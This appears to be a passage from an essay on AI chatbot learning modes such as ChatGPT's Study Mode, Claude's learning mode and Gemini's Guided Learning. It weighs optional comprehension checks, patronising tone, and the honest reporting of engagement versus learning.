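Quizzes take time, and an adult who has asked a simple question may find them patronising. *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature* (Langreo, 2025) quotes Leah Belsky, who leads education at OpenAI, as saying that "learning requires friction", and guided hints did help people with the coin-weighing puzzle. But friction is useful only to someone who wants to learn, and the University of Pittsburgh tells its users that Claude's learning mode takes longer than getting a quick answer.

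The chatbot can offer one question and let the user decline it. "Would you like to try one without the explanation?" is less patronising than "Let's see if you really understood", although no study has compared the two. Users can usually leave learning modes as well. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* notes that people can switch off Claude's learning mode at any time.

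If users can refuse a check of what they learned, a refusal doesn't show whether the explanation worked, and the chatbot should record only that it has not tested the user. Users who accept may be more confident or more interested than those who refuse, so a company can't present their scores as typical of all its users.

A chatbot that keeps pointing out what people might not know could also discourage them. Heymans (2025) says in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that learners valued having a safe place to ask any question and Google designed the mode to be "judgment-free". General warnings about forgetting could be inaccurate as well as discouraging. The Middlebury students already underestimated their test scores, and students who learned about foresight bias became underconfident.

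The best reply is to report the evidence without judging the user. An AI system can say "We haven't tested this yet" instead of "You may not really understand this", which expresses doubt about the user. Praise for a specific answer is also accurate when the answer deserves it. Meares felt encouraged when Gemini called a quiz answer "perfecto", and that praise was only about the one answer, not about future fluency in Spanish.

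Feeling that one understands is also linked with motivation, and people who feel they are making progress may keep studying. In Sierra Leone, teachers said pupils rushed to class and asked for more time with Gemini, and the researchers considered the heavy use as promising as the test results. But motivation does not guarantee learning. Adak and colleagues cite an AI tutor that increased engagement but gave no significant short-term advantage over reading. A company can report that people enjoyed its lessons or returned for more, as long as it measured those things and does not describe them as learning.
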